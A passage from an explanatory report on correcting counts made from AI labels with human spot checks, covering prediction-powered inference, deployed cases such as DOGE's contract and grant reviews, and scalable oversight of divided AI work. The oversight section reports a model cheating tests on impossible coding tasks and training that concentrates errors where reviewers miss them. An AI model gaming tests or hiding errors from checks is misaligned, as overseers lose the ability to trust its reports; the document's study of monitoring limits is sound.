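The refinement comes from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, who multiply the model's contribution by a weight λ:

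> estimated share = human average over the sample + λ × (model's average over all documents − model's average over the sample)

When λ is 0, the model has no effect on the estimate, and when λ is 1, the formula is the plain version above. The part in brackets measures how typical the sample is. The filter accepts 29 reports per 1,000 on average. If it accepts 40 in the sample, the sample probably also contains too many stuck valves, so the formula lowers the human estimate.

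The best λ for the stuck valves is 0.32, because only about a third of the accepted reports are true matches. A sample with 11 extra accepted reports probably contains three or four extra stuck valves, but the plain version would subtract all 11. The tuned weight reduces the margin to 516, which is what about 1,430 human labels would give on their own. In general, if the human and model labels have a correlation of ρ, tuning reduces the number of human labels needed for a given margin by a fraction ρ². Here ρ is 0.55, so the reduction is 30%.

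An analyst can use this relationship to choose a sample size before paying for labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with a software package for such calculations. But the analyst has to estimate ρ from a pilot sample or an earlier study, and an estimate that is too high will result in too few labels.

The tuned estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026), but analysts usually estimate λ from the same small set of labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) calculates that, for normally distributed data, the tuned estimate then improves on human labels alone only if the size of the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.21 for 25 labels and 0.10 for 100. If the analyst estimates λ on one half of the labels and applies it to the other, the thresholds rise to 0.31 and 0.14.

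The stuck-valve filter meets all of these thresholds, but labels for a rare condition are far from normally distributed. A random sample of 100 reports contains no stuck valve 37% of the time. The human estimate, the estimated λ, and the margin from the standard formula are then all zero. Even 1,000 labels contain only about ten stuck valves, so the analyst should use an interval designed for small counts.

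### Checking some documents more often than others

So far, every report has had the same chance of a human check. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allow unequal chances in a method called design-based supervised learning. It gives each document a corrected label:

> corrected label = *g* + (*R*/π) × (human label − *g*)

Here *g* is a prediction of the human label, π is the document's chance of a human check, and *R* is 1 if a person checked it and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, *g* is the filter's own answer. Suppose each report has a 1% chance of a check, and the filter wrongly labels 100 reports as 1, meaning a stuck valve. On average, people check one of these reports, and its corrected label is 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99. The 99 unchecked reports keep the label 1. The 100 labels then add up to zero, the correct number of stuck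 valves in those reports.

A corrected label of −99 makes no sense for a single report, but the analyst can use these labels in averages, comparisons between groups, and regressions. Egami and colleagues also train *g* on the human-labelled documents instead of using the model's answer directly. For an accepted report, *g* might then predict 0.32 instead of 1, which has much the same effect as tuning λ. They train *g* on one part of the sample and apply it to another, so that it isn't tested on the labels used to train it.

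The method's central assumption is that every document has a known, nonzero chance π of being checked by a person. If reviewers skip handwritten reports because they are tedious to read, those reports have no chance of being checked, and no weighting can correct the filter's errors on them. If reviewers pick whatever looks suspicious, nobody knows the chance that they would have picked any given report. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, therefore advise researchers to document these chances when they publish their data.

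Egami and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning by estimating the share of texts in each category, with 100 human labels per dataset. On a misinformation dataset, Flan-UL2, an older open model, labelled 78% of the texts correctly. The share calculated from its labels alone was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value less than 1% of the time. With design-based supervised learning, the intervals contained it 96% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the model labelled only 57% of the texts correctly, the typical error was 4.9 points with the method and 5.0 with human labels alone, so adding poor model labels did no harm but helped little.

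A sample can be much more informative if some reports are more likely to be chosen than others. With 1,000 labels, the best split for estimating the number of stuck valves would be about 384 accepted and 616 rejected reports. In theory, this reduces the margin of error from 516 to about 221. But a sample of 616 rejected reports has a 73% chance of containing no missed faults, and the usual formula would then treat the number of missed faults among all rejected reports as exactly zero. It would be safer to report about 950 stuck valves among the accepted reports, give or take 137, plus between zero and about 470 among the rejected ones.

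*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) applies design-based supervised learning to an audit of software that removes signs of race from documents used in charging decisions. A model had assessed 4,879 documents, and a person checked 103 of them: 78 short ones and 25 long ones. Each short document had a 3.84% chance of selection, so it represents about 26 documents, while each long one represents about 140. A single mistake in a long document therefore has a large effect on the estimate. Even if the reviewer found no mistakes in the 25 long documents, up to about 11% of all long documents could still contain them.

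*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, selected reports for human checking based on the probability the model gave each one. The researchers drew 100 reports with probabilities above 0.95 and 25 with probabilities below 0.30, and sampled heavily in between, where they expected to learn most about errors. They weighted each report by the inverse of its chance of selection. None of the truly negative reports they checked had been classified as positive, but they did not treat specificity as exactly 1 when calculating uncertainty. Their error rates cover only reports that had passed a first stage, so they don't account for cases lost at that stage.

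*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that sampling groups at different rates saves the most human work when the model predicts human ratings well in some groups and badly in others. Correcting a total also takes fewer human labels than correcting the count for each group. If people label a random 1% of all reports, the sample will include on average only 0.4 of the 40 stuck-valve reports from Plant 7, so the engineers can't correct that plant's count without labelling more of its reports.

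### Using the model's confidence to choose documents

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, let the model's stated confidence determine which documents people check. Their method, confidence-driven inference, works like this:

1. The model labels every document and then states how likely each label is to be right.
2. People label a first batch, and a simple statistical model learns how the size of the errors depends on the stated confidence.
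3. The system gives documents with larger expected errors a higher chance of a human check, and updates these chances after each batch.
4. The final estimate weights each checked document by the inverse of its chance of selection and tunes λ.

The researchers tested it with GPT-4o and 500 human labels on collections of 2,000 to 5,480 texts. The last two columns show the change in effective sample size compared with human labels alone. A 30% gain means the 500 labels were as informative as 650.

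| Quantity estimated | 90% intervals from model labels alone that were right | Gain with random sampling | Gain with confidence-driven inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 52% | −17% | 30% |
| Effect of words like "we" on politeness | 69% | −8% | 319% |
| Link between words like "proven" and agreement that global warming is serious | 0% | 14% | 103% |
| Share of left-leaning news texts | 2% | 21% | 30% |
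| Share of right-leaning news texts | 90% | 61% | 64% |

On global warming, the model's labels alone gave a result in the wrong direction, even though they agreed with the human labels better than on the other topics. The table probably overstates the benefit of choosing documents by confidence, because the random-sampling method used a fixed λ of 1 while the confidence-driven method tuned λ. An untuned correction with an unhelpful model would produce negative figures like the two in the table.

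The method assumes that the texts represent the population of interest and that the researchers control which ones people label. It gains precision only if the filter tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the filter is confident about all 50 missed faults, so each has only a 0.1% chance of being checked. In about 19 samples out of 20, people would find none of them, and the count would be about 50 too low. In the other, they would usually find a single missed fault, which would add 1,000 to the count. An analyst draws only one sample, so the estimate can be far off even though it is right on average.

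### The test of 21 remedies

Baumann and colleagues tested both methods in their study of how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions about differences between groups. They chose texts for human labelling at random, by lowest confidence, or by predicted error. They then used the human labels alone, substituted them for the model's labels on those texts, or applied a statistical correction. The last two options also need a model, so the researchers either picked one at random, picked one by its score on the human labels, or always used GPT-4o. These choices combine to give 21 remedies.

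In about 10% of cases, analysts using only 100 human labels would have found a difference that did not exist. Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave false positives in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. This is expected because replacing 100 of 10,000 labels leaves 99% of the model's answers unchanged. Confidence-driven inference reduced the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably.

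The corrections also missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points. Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose two plants have 1,000 reports each, with 40 stuck valves at the first and 20 at the second, and people label 50 reports from each. They will find about two stuck valves at the first plant and one at the second, which is too little evidence of a difference. An uncorrected analysis treats all 2,000 model labels as correct, so it can detect the difference, but it can also report a difference created by the model's mistakes.

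With 1,000 human labels, using the labels alone gave the best results on average, and the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that a tuned correction is never worse than human labels alone, because that claim is about the precision of an estimate in large samples, with the same documents labelled either way. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that choosing documents by unreliable confidence scores can give a larger error than labelling a random sample and ignoring the model. Baumann and colleagues also scored significance rather than precision, so an accurate estimate with a wide margin of error could count as wrong.

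How the texts were chosen made little difference. Choosing the model that did best on the human labels lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. When researchers could get only very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model sometimes helped.

### Mistakes and disagreement in the human labels

All these corrections move the count towards what the reviewers would have found by reading every report, so the reviewers' mistakes carry over into the corrected count. If they recognise every stuck valve but also wrongly mark 1% of the other reports, the corrected count will centre on 1,990 instead of 1,000. More labels would narrow the interval, but it would still centre on 1,990.

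For a rare condition, a second reading can quickly remove many of these mistakes. In a sample of 1,000 reports, the reviewers would mark about 20 as describing stuck valves, 10 of them wrongly, and a second person could reread all 20. This works only if the second person judges the reports independently. Gligorić and colleagues warn that paid online annotators may use language models. If so, the "human" labels could repeat the filter's mistakes, and the correction would leave them in the count.

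Careful reviewers sometimes disagree because the question is unclear. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents act safely, people judged 84 scenarios and agreed 89% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.76). The majority verdict of five model judges matched the human reference labels on 66 of the 84 scenarios (79%). Some of the 18 mismatches may reflect doubtful cases rather than mistakes by the models.

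The researchers removed four scenarios from the benchmark because reviewers could not settle on a defensible label. An analyst counting incidents can't set aside disputed reports, because every report must be either counted or not. Collecting more labels won't settle whether suspected faults belong in the count.

Dell and Rambachan see such disagreements as a sign that the definition may need more work. In their view, checking a model against human labels tests whether the model follows a written rule that others can inspect and criticise. It does not assume that people are more reliable than models. If the engineers decide to exclude suspected faults, they can relabel the affected reports in their sample and recalculate the correction. They don't have to run the filter again, because the method also works with answers to the old question, though the margin of error will be wider if those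 answers fit the new definition less well.

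## What deployed analyses show

The researchers who tested these corrections had human labels for every text, so they could measure how far each estimate was from the right answer. An organisation that uses a model because nobody has time to read the documents usually doesn't have those labels, so what outsiders can learn about its errors depends on what it tests, stores and publishes.

### Estimating counts in a commercial product

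OuterSignal, a New York company, sells software that searches a customer's records for groups of people who meet a condition written in plain language. A small classifier first gives each record a score between 0 and 1. A language model then answers yes or no for each record that scores at least 0.10, and the rest get a "no". This takes at least half an hour for more than 500,000 records, which is too long for a user who only wants to check whether a condition is well worded.

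Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *SignalCount*, describe how the company estimates the number of matches within a few seconds, without calling the judge. All of them work for OuterSignal. Their made-up example is a hospital looking for diabetes patients who stopped taking the drug metformin because their blood sugar stayed high:

1. Ordinary code finds that 50,000 patients meet the exact conditions, such as age and diagnosis, and draws a random sample of 1,000.
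2. The classifier scores the notes of each sampled patient.
3. A table converts each score into the probability that the judge would answer yes. Here 50 patients get a probability of 0.8 and the other 950 get zero.
4. Code averages the probabilities, which gives 0.04, and multiplies by 50,000. The estimate is 2,000 patients.

The table comes from the company's logs, which hold both the classifier's score and the judge's verdict for past records. If the judge accepted about 80% of past records with a certain score, the table gives 0.8 for that score. Probabilities that match observed frequencies are called calibrated.

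The user also sees a 90% interval, here 418 to 2,808. Sampling error accounts for about 450 patients on each side. The rest allows for the table being wrong for this question, which a larger sample would not fix. The company based that allowance on the errors of past estimates and made it larger on the low side because most of the large errors were overestimates.

To test the intervals, the researchers ran 2,119 estimates for hundreds of customers. They repeatedly split the customers into three groups, fitted the table on one and the allowance on another, and tested the result on the third. On average, 92.0% of the held-out intervals contained the count that the full pipeline returned. For an earlier version, the figure was 85.5% on held-out customers, compared with 91.4% on customers whose data had helped to set its allowance.

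The intervals contain the true count 92% of the time partly because they are wide. Their median width is 1.59 times the true count, so an interval for 1,000 matches would typically span about 1,600. Scoring more records would barely improve the estimate itself. In one test, doubling the sample from 500 to 1,000 records reduced the median error only from 29.5% to 29.3%.

### Calibrated over records, biased for each question

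The held-out estimates added up to 1.15 times the pipeline's counts. The cause is easiest to see in the earlier version, which overestimated rare conditions and underestimated common ones. Its estimates added up to 2.26 times the true total for conditions that fewer than 1% of records met, and 0.90 times for conditions that more than 20% met. Over all 1.66 million scored records, these errors nearly cancelled, and the probabilities added up to 1.01 times the number that the judge had accepted.

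Invented figures show how both results can hold at once:

| Questions | Judge's count | Estimate | Estimate divided by count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare conditions | 400 | 900 | 2.25 |
| Common conditions | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 |
| All together | 5,400 | 5,400 | 1.00 |

A likely reason is that the same score is less likely to indicate a true match when a condition is rare. Suppose true matches are 20 times as likely as non-matches to get a certain score. If 9% of records match, about 66% of the records with that score are true matches. That share falls to 17% if only 1% of records match and rises to 90% if 30% do. A table fitted on all the questions together gives the score roughly the same probability for every question, so it overestimates the probability of a match for rare conditions and underestimates it for common ones.

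Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues tried the adjusted count, which is the Rogan–Gladen correction under its machine-learning name, on 208 estimates from an earlier study. These are the estimates' totals divided by the true totals:

| Share of records that truly match | Average of probabilities | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 1.45 | 0 |
| 1% to 5% | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| 5% to 20% | 1.12 | 1.06 |
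| Above 20% | 0.92 | 1.05 |

The adjusted count did better for common conditions but returned zero for every condition with a prevalence below 1%. Another method estimates how common each condition is and rescales the probabilities to fit. In the main study, it brought the overall total to within 4% of the truth but raised the median error of individual estimates from 28.7% to 66.7%. It assumes that matches for every question get the same spread of scores, which may not be true. The company kept the biased estimate and relied on the wider interval.

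The "true" count in all these tests comes from the production pipeline itself. Records that the pipeline has never evaluated count as noes, as do records that the classifier scored too low to send to the judge. The tests use the judge as the reference model, so its mistakes count as correct answers. The researchers leave the judge's agreement with independent labels outside the scope of their paper.

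They also chose the test questions themselves, drawing from each range of match rates and collection sizes, so coverage on customers' own mix of questions may differ from 92%. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the data are customers' records, which the company cannot release.

### Counting conversations that researchers do not read

AI companies use similar methods to study what people do with their chatbots. They ask a model to classify or describe each conversation, then count the labels. Anthropic introduced its system for this in *Clio* (2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes the main steps. A model writes a short description of each request, leaving out personal details, and the system groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. It removes small groups, for instance those with fewer than 50 conversations. Another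 model call then grades how well each remaining summary protects privacy, on a scale from 1 to 5.

That last check doesn't test whether a summary is accurate. A summary that described a group of tax questions as recipe requests could get the top grade as long as it identified nobody. Removing small groups also hides rare uses. If 40 people out of 100,000 asked for help with the same task, it might not appear in the results, even if the model described all 40 requests correctly.

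*Clio* warns that personal details could get past several safeguards if their failures are correlated. Validators that share mistakes have the same weakness. Anthropic says it regularly audits the privacy protections and evaluates the system.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported results from a new classifier that sorts Claude's outputs into more than 30 types. It labelled 93% of conversations as producing an identifiable output, most often an explanation (17%) or a document or report (15%). Around 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays, and just under 50% at weekends.

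Moderate classification errors would probably not overturn the weekend result. If the classifier had a recall and specificity of 90% on every day of the week, a measured rise from 35% to 50% would correspond to a true rise from about 31% to 50%. The estimate for a category with a true share of 1% is much less reliable, because a false positive rate of 1% would roughly double it.

Some results can be compared with outside events. Conversations labelled as tax-related were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. This is good evidence that the labels pick up tax questions, but it doesn't confirm the size of the increase. If half the tax labels on an average May day were wrong, and the same number were wrong on 14 April, the true increase would be fifteenfold.

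Some measures have no outside check. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) measured Claude's success by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. A model that mistook a wrong answer for a correct one during a conversation might make the same mistake when rating the transcript.

OpenAI says that researchers in its 2025 study of ChatGPT use did not read users' messages and relied on automated tools to categorise them. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents the researchers from checking the labels against the text of a random sample of those messages, so they have to test the labelling on conversations from another source.

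According to a critical newsletter, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the study validated its classifiers on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the human annotators often disagreed with each other. If that is right, the test could detect a poor classifier but was too small to measure the accuracy of a good one precisely. Even if all 149 labels were correct, the true error rate could still be about 2%, and a category with a 1% share would appear only once or twice in the sample. The result would also apply to ChatGPT's users only if their messages were about as easy to classify as those in WildChat.

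### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The contract tool that produced the $34 million errors also recommended which Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia wrote the first version on his second day at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), according to ProPublica. One model call extracted details from each contract, and a second classified whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that Veterans Affairs could cancel it. Veterans Affairs said it had 76,000 contracts under review, and the tool flagged more than 2,000.

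ProPublica published parts of the prompts with comments from experts. The prompts instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but did not explain which other services a hospital needs for that care. The model therefore flagged internet service for the department's offices as several steps removed from patients.

Both calls received only the first few pages of a document, which made this worse. Lavingia said he had to use an older model the department already had under contract. For one contract, the first call filled every field with "not found", but the second still classified it as munchable, on the assumption that it was for administrative services. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. A simple rule could have stopped the second call whenever the first had found nothing.

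ProPublica also found that the only clarifications based on past errors addressed contracts the tool had failed to flag. Such revisions can raise recall while lowering specificity, and a programmer who checks only for missed contracts won't notice the drop in specificity. If 74,000 of the 76,000 contracts should have been kept, each percentage point of lost specificity would add 740 wrong flags.

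The main safeguard was human review. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody terminated a contract without it and that he would never recommend acting on the code's output alone. Pete Kasperowicz, the department's press secretary, said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before any decision.

Employees said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. One recalled having only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Both predate Lavingia's tool, so they don't show how carefully anyone reviewed its list.

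Reporters identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Reviewers may have had good reasons for some of these cancellations, so this figure is not a count of mistakes. Democratic members of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee later identified 655 cancelled contracts in all. ProPublica reports that the department's earlier lists had contained dozens fewer, along with significant errors, and that two senators then asked the department's inspector general to investigate. Without a reliable list of decisions, outsiders can't work out how many of the tool's mistakes the reviewers caught.

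### Humanities grants in a court record

A second DOGE review is much better documented because it ended in court. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled in May on the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. The agency's staff had rated each grant's connection to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) as low, medium, high or not applicable. A DOGE employee, Justin Fox, then gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants that staff had rated not applicable. For each grant, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to answer yes or no with a brief explanation.

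Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT linked DEI to a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also linked DEI to a project to digitise old books with movable flaps, on the grounds that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

The procedure favoured false positives before the model answered. The words "at all" allowed weak connections to count, and Fox used ChatGPT only on grants that people had already rated as unrelated. Like a second pass over reports that a filter has rejected, this step could add grants to the list but could not remove any that staff had wrongly linked to DEI. The court also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred which answer Fox wanted. This is speculation, but a researcher could test it by asking about the same descriptions in neutral wording.

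Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, noticed the problem when he reviewed the list with ChatGPT's explanations, though nobody told him where they came from. He wrote that grants should keep their funding if the explanation showed no connection to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, while about 40 from the Biden years survived. With roughly 97% of the grants cancelled, ChatGPT's labels could not have done much to separate those that lost funding from those that kept it.

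The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", the Free Speech Center reports. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment and equal protection and had acted without legal authority, according to the ACLS (2026), a federation of scholarly organisations and one of the plaintiffs. None of these findings depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong. She ordered the government to rescind the cancellations but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the White House and the agency did not immediately comment.

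ChatGPT's role came out only because the plaintiffs obtained internal documents. The government's first official record contained 27 documents and no mention of AI. After the court ordered a fuller record, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, including a spreadsheet with ChatGPT's answer and explanation for each grant. The opinion discusses only a few striking examples, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. But the ACLS has put the spreadsheets online, so a researcher could define DEI and then check a random sample of the answers.

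### Why known cases give no error rate

Suppose 1,000 organisations run analyses like these and 100 make serious errors. If reporters uncover 5% of those failures and vendors publish accounts of ten successes, the public record contains five failures and ten successes. The record would look the same if 500 organisations made serious errors and reporters uncovered 1% of the failures.

The chance that a failure becomes public also varies with the type of organisation. ProPublica's story began when a source contacted one of its reporters, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025). The source supplied internal documents and later an SD card with the code and some of its results. The humanities case needed people who had lost money and could sue. A company that miscounts its potential customers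 may never find out, and outsiders have little reason to investigate.

False positives are also more likely to become public than missed matches, because a scholar who loses a grant has a reason to complain, while nobody complains about a wasteful contract the tool overlooked. Both government cases therefore provide many examples of poor specificity but little evidence about recall.

Vendors can keep bad results to themselves. OuterSignal reported an unflattering bias, which makes its account more credible, but a competitor with worse results might have published nothing. Most of what outsiders know about Pinterest's system and the California police-records project also comes from people who worked on them.

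To estimate an error rate for the field, researchers would need a list of deployed systems, a random sample from that list, and human labels for some of each system's output. They would also have to decide what counts as an error, since a misread contract value matters less if staff corrected it before anyone made a decision. OuterSignal's 15% is the error in a total, measured against a model's answers. Averaging it with other systems' figures would be meaningless even if the systems had been chosen at random.

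## What spot checks can tell an overseer of divided AI work

People who supervise AI systems on larger tasks, such as writing software or doing research, also face more output than anyone has time to read, and some of it may be too difficult for them to judge even with enough time. Researchers call this the scalable oversight problem. One proposed solution is to divide a task until each part is small enough for a person to check.

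Factored cognition means dividing thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, introduces it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, by its own clock, and 100 assistants of its own. Two layers of assistants provide about 2,500 hours of work, though nobody works for more than 15 minutes. Ought hoped that people would eventually be able to spot-check experts' arguments in fields they knew nothing about.

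Document analysis is a simple case of divided AI work. The work splits into 100,000 similar parts, one for each incident report. A person can check most answers by reading only the report each answer came from, and ordinary code combines the answers.

### What random checks detect

Suppose *k* of *N* parts are bad and an overseer checks *n* of them at random. As with the clean sample of 300 answers, the chance that every check lands on a good part is about (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*. Therefore

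> chance of meeting at least one bad part ≈ 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*

The approximation works when the overseer checks only a small share of the parts. The last column below uses the exact calculation, because some of its samples are large.

| Bad parts in 100,000 | Chance that 300 checks meet one | Chance that 1,000 checks meet one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
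| 100 | 26% | 63% | About 2,950 |
| 10 | 3% | 10% | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1% | 95,000 |

Random checks work well when the total harm is the sum of the harm from each bad part. Suppose a job has about 100,000 parts, each bad part costs $5,000, and the overseer has all the work redone if any check finds a bad part. If *k* of the *N* parts are bad, the expected number that get through 300 checks is *k*(1 − *k*/*N*)^300. This number peaks at about 122, when roughly 330 parts are bad, because with more bad parts the overseer will probably find one. The expected loss never exceeds about $610,000, however many parts are bad.

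Such a limit does not help if an error in a single part of the work can cause a disaster. Suppose one report describes a safety valve that stuck shut on a boiler still in use, and the filter wrongly rejects it. A sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including that report. The overseer would do better to check every report that mentions a safety valve, but this requires knowing in advance which parts of the work are dangerous.

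The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad part they see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad parts they see, 300 checks have a 78% chance of exposing at least one of 1,000 bad parts, instead of 95%. More checks will not expose a kind of error that reviewers never recognise.

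### Three assumptions about the parts

An overseer who relies on spot checks to judge the whole task makes three assumptions:

- A person can judge each part alone.
- Errors do not depend on whether or how someone will check for them.
- Correct parts make a correct whole.

A reviewer who checks a summary against only its source passage can miss errors that depend on information elsewhere. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a scene from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but a model that saw only the passage summarised it as a marriage proposal. A reviewer with the same passage could easily accept the summary. Similarly, a reviewer who reads only an incident report saying that a valve stuck may not know that a later report traces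 the problem to a faulty gauge.

Checks can affect how many errors occur, because people and models adapt to them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people verified more when they felt accountable for their decisions. Staff who know which reports an overseer will check may therefore take more care over those than over the rest. The overseer can prevent this by choosing the sample after the work is finished.

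Checking a random sample does not prevent a model from learning what reviewers miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training on human approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, of which reviewers would recognise 900. Training on their feedback removes 850 of the recognisable errors and none of the others. Reviewers can now recognise only 50 of the 150 remaining errors, so a random sample would lead them to estimate an error rate a third of the true one.

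Automatic checks can have the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. When the cheating succeeds, the tests pass programs they should reject.

The overall answer can be wrong even when every partial answer is correct, if someone has divided the question badly. Suppose the engineers want to know which valve type is least reliable. They have a language model extract the valve type from every stuck-valve report, and code counts the reports for each type.

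| Valve type | Reports of a stuck valve | Valves installed | Share that stuck, at one report per valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 30,000 | 2% |
| B | 200 | 2,000 | 10% |

Type A ranks first by number of reports, although type B valves stick five times as often. Every extraction is right, so an overseer could check them all without finding the mistake, which was to ask only about the reports and not about how many valves of each type were installed.

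An argument can also be wrong even though every step looks right. Take these three steps:

1. The March inspection found no faulty valves at Plant 4.
2. A plant with no faulty valves is safe to start up.
3. Plant 4 is therefore safe to start up.

Suppose the inspectors used "faulty" only for leaks, while the safety manual uses it for any defect, including sticking. One reviewer checks the first statement against the inspection report, another checks the second against the manual, and each finds the statement correct. A third, who sees only the three sentences, agrees that the conclusion follows. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the two definitions, and no reviewer was assigned to do that.

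### Trials with film reviews and novels

Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge estimated how likely one claim or subclaim was to be true, given the evidence for that step. An argument passed only if every step passed.

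The researchers analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, using 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When the arguments had two levels, the best scoring rule passed 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, for a precision of 91% and a recall of 42%. But Ought chose that rule, which gave great weight to the most sceptical judges, after seeing the results. A less extreme rule had a precision of 60% and a recall of 50%.

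Nine false claims passed under the less extreme rule, and judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges saw the step that contained this gap, so dividing the argument had not hidden it. The second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

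Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used the same kind of division to train a model to summarise novels. GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so code split each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two model outputs. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for it. At the higher levels, that text consisted of earlier summaries, so they rated a summary as good even if it faithfully repeated an earlier mistake.

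Dividing the work made human feedback affordable, because collecting it on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. A person could also trace an isolated fact in the final summary back through the levels of summaries to the original passage.

OpenAI had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step, so an overseer who saw only the ratings for the steps would have overestimated the quality of the full summaries.

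Some of the problems were not errors in any one part. In an example from Wu and colleagues, small details together suggest growing love or resentment. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, even if the feeling is a main theme of the book. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests dividing the work of overseeing AI summaries in a similar way for public debates with very many participants. A concern that many people hint at but few state outright could disappear from those summaries in the same way.

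### Models that divide the work themselves

In these trials, people or fixed code decided how to divide the task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) leave that decision to a model. Their system stores a long text outside the prompt and gives the model the text's length and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code that splits the text, sends the pieces to other model calls and combines the replies. If the system allows more than one level, those calls can divide their pieces further.

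The researchers tested this on 50 counting and comparison tasks from the Oolong benchmark, each about 131,000 tokens long, and on 20 harder questions about pairs of items. The GPT-5 version used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces. These are the scores in percent:

| Set-up | GPT-5, Oolong | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, Oolong | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in one prompt | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
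| Code, but no further model calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Both models did better with one level of calls than with a single prompt. More levels helped GPT-5, especially on pairs, but made Qwen3-Coder worse on Oolong. The researchers say this decline happened because Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and each further level spread the problem to more calls.

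Another test shows how much the choice of division matters. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of subproblems that depend on one another. They ran the model alone, then let it divide the problems, and finally gave it hints on how to divide them.

| GPT-5.2 | Overall | Mathematics | Computer science | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 38.7% | 26.0% | 40.4% | 36.6% |
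| Divides the problems itself | 50.6% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 93.0% |
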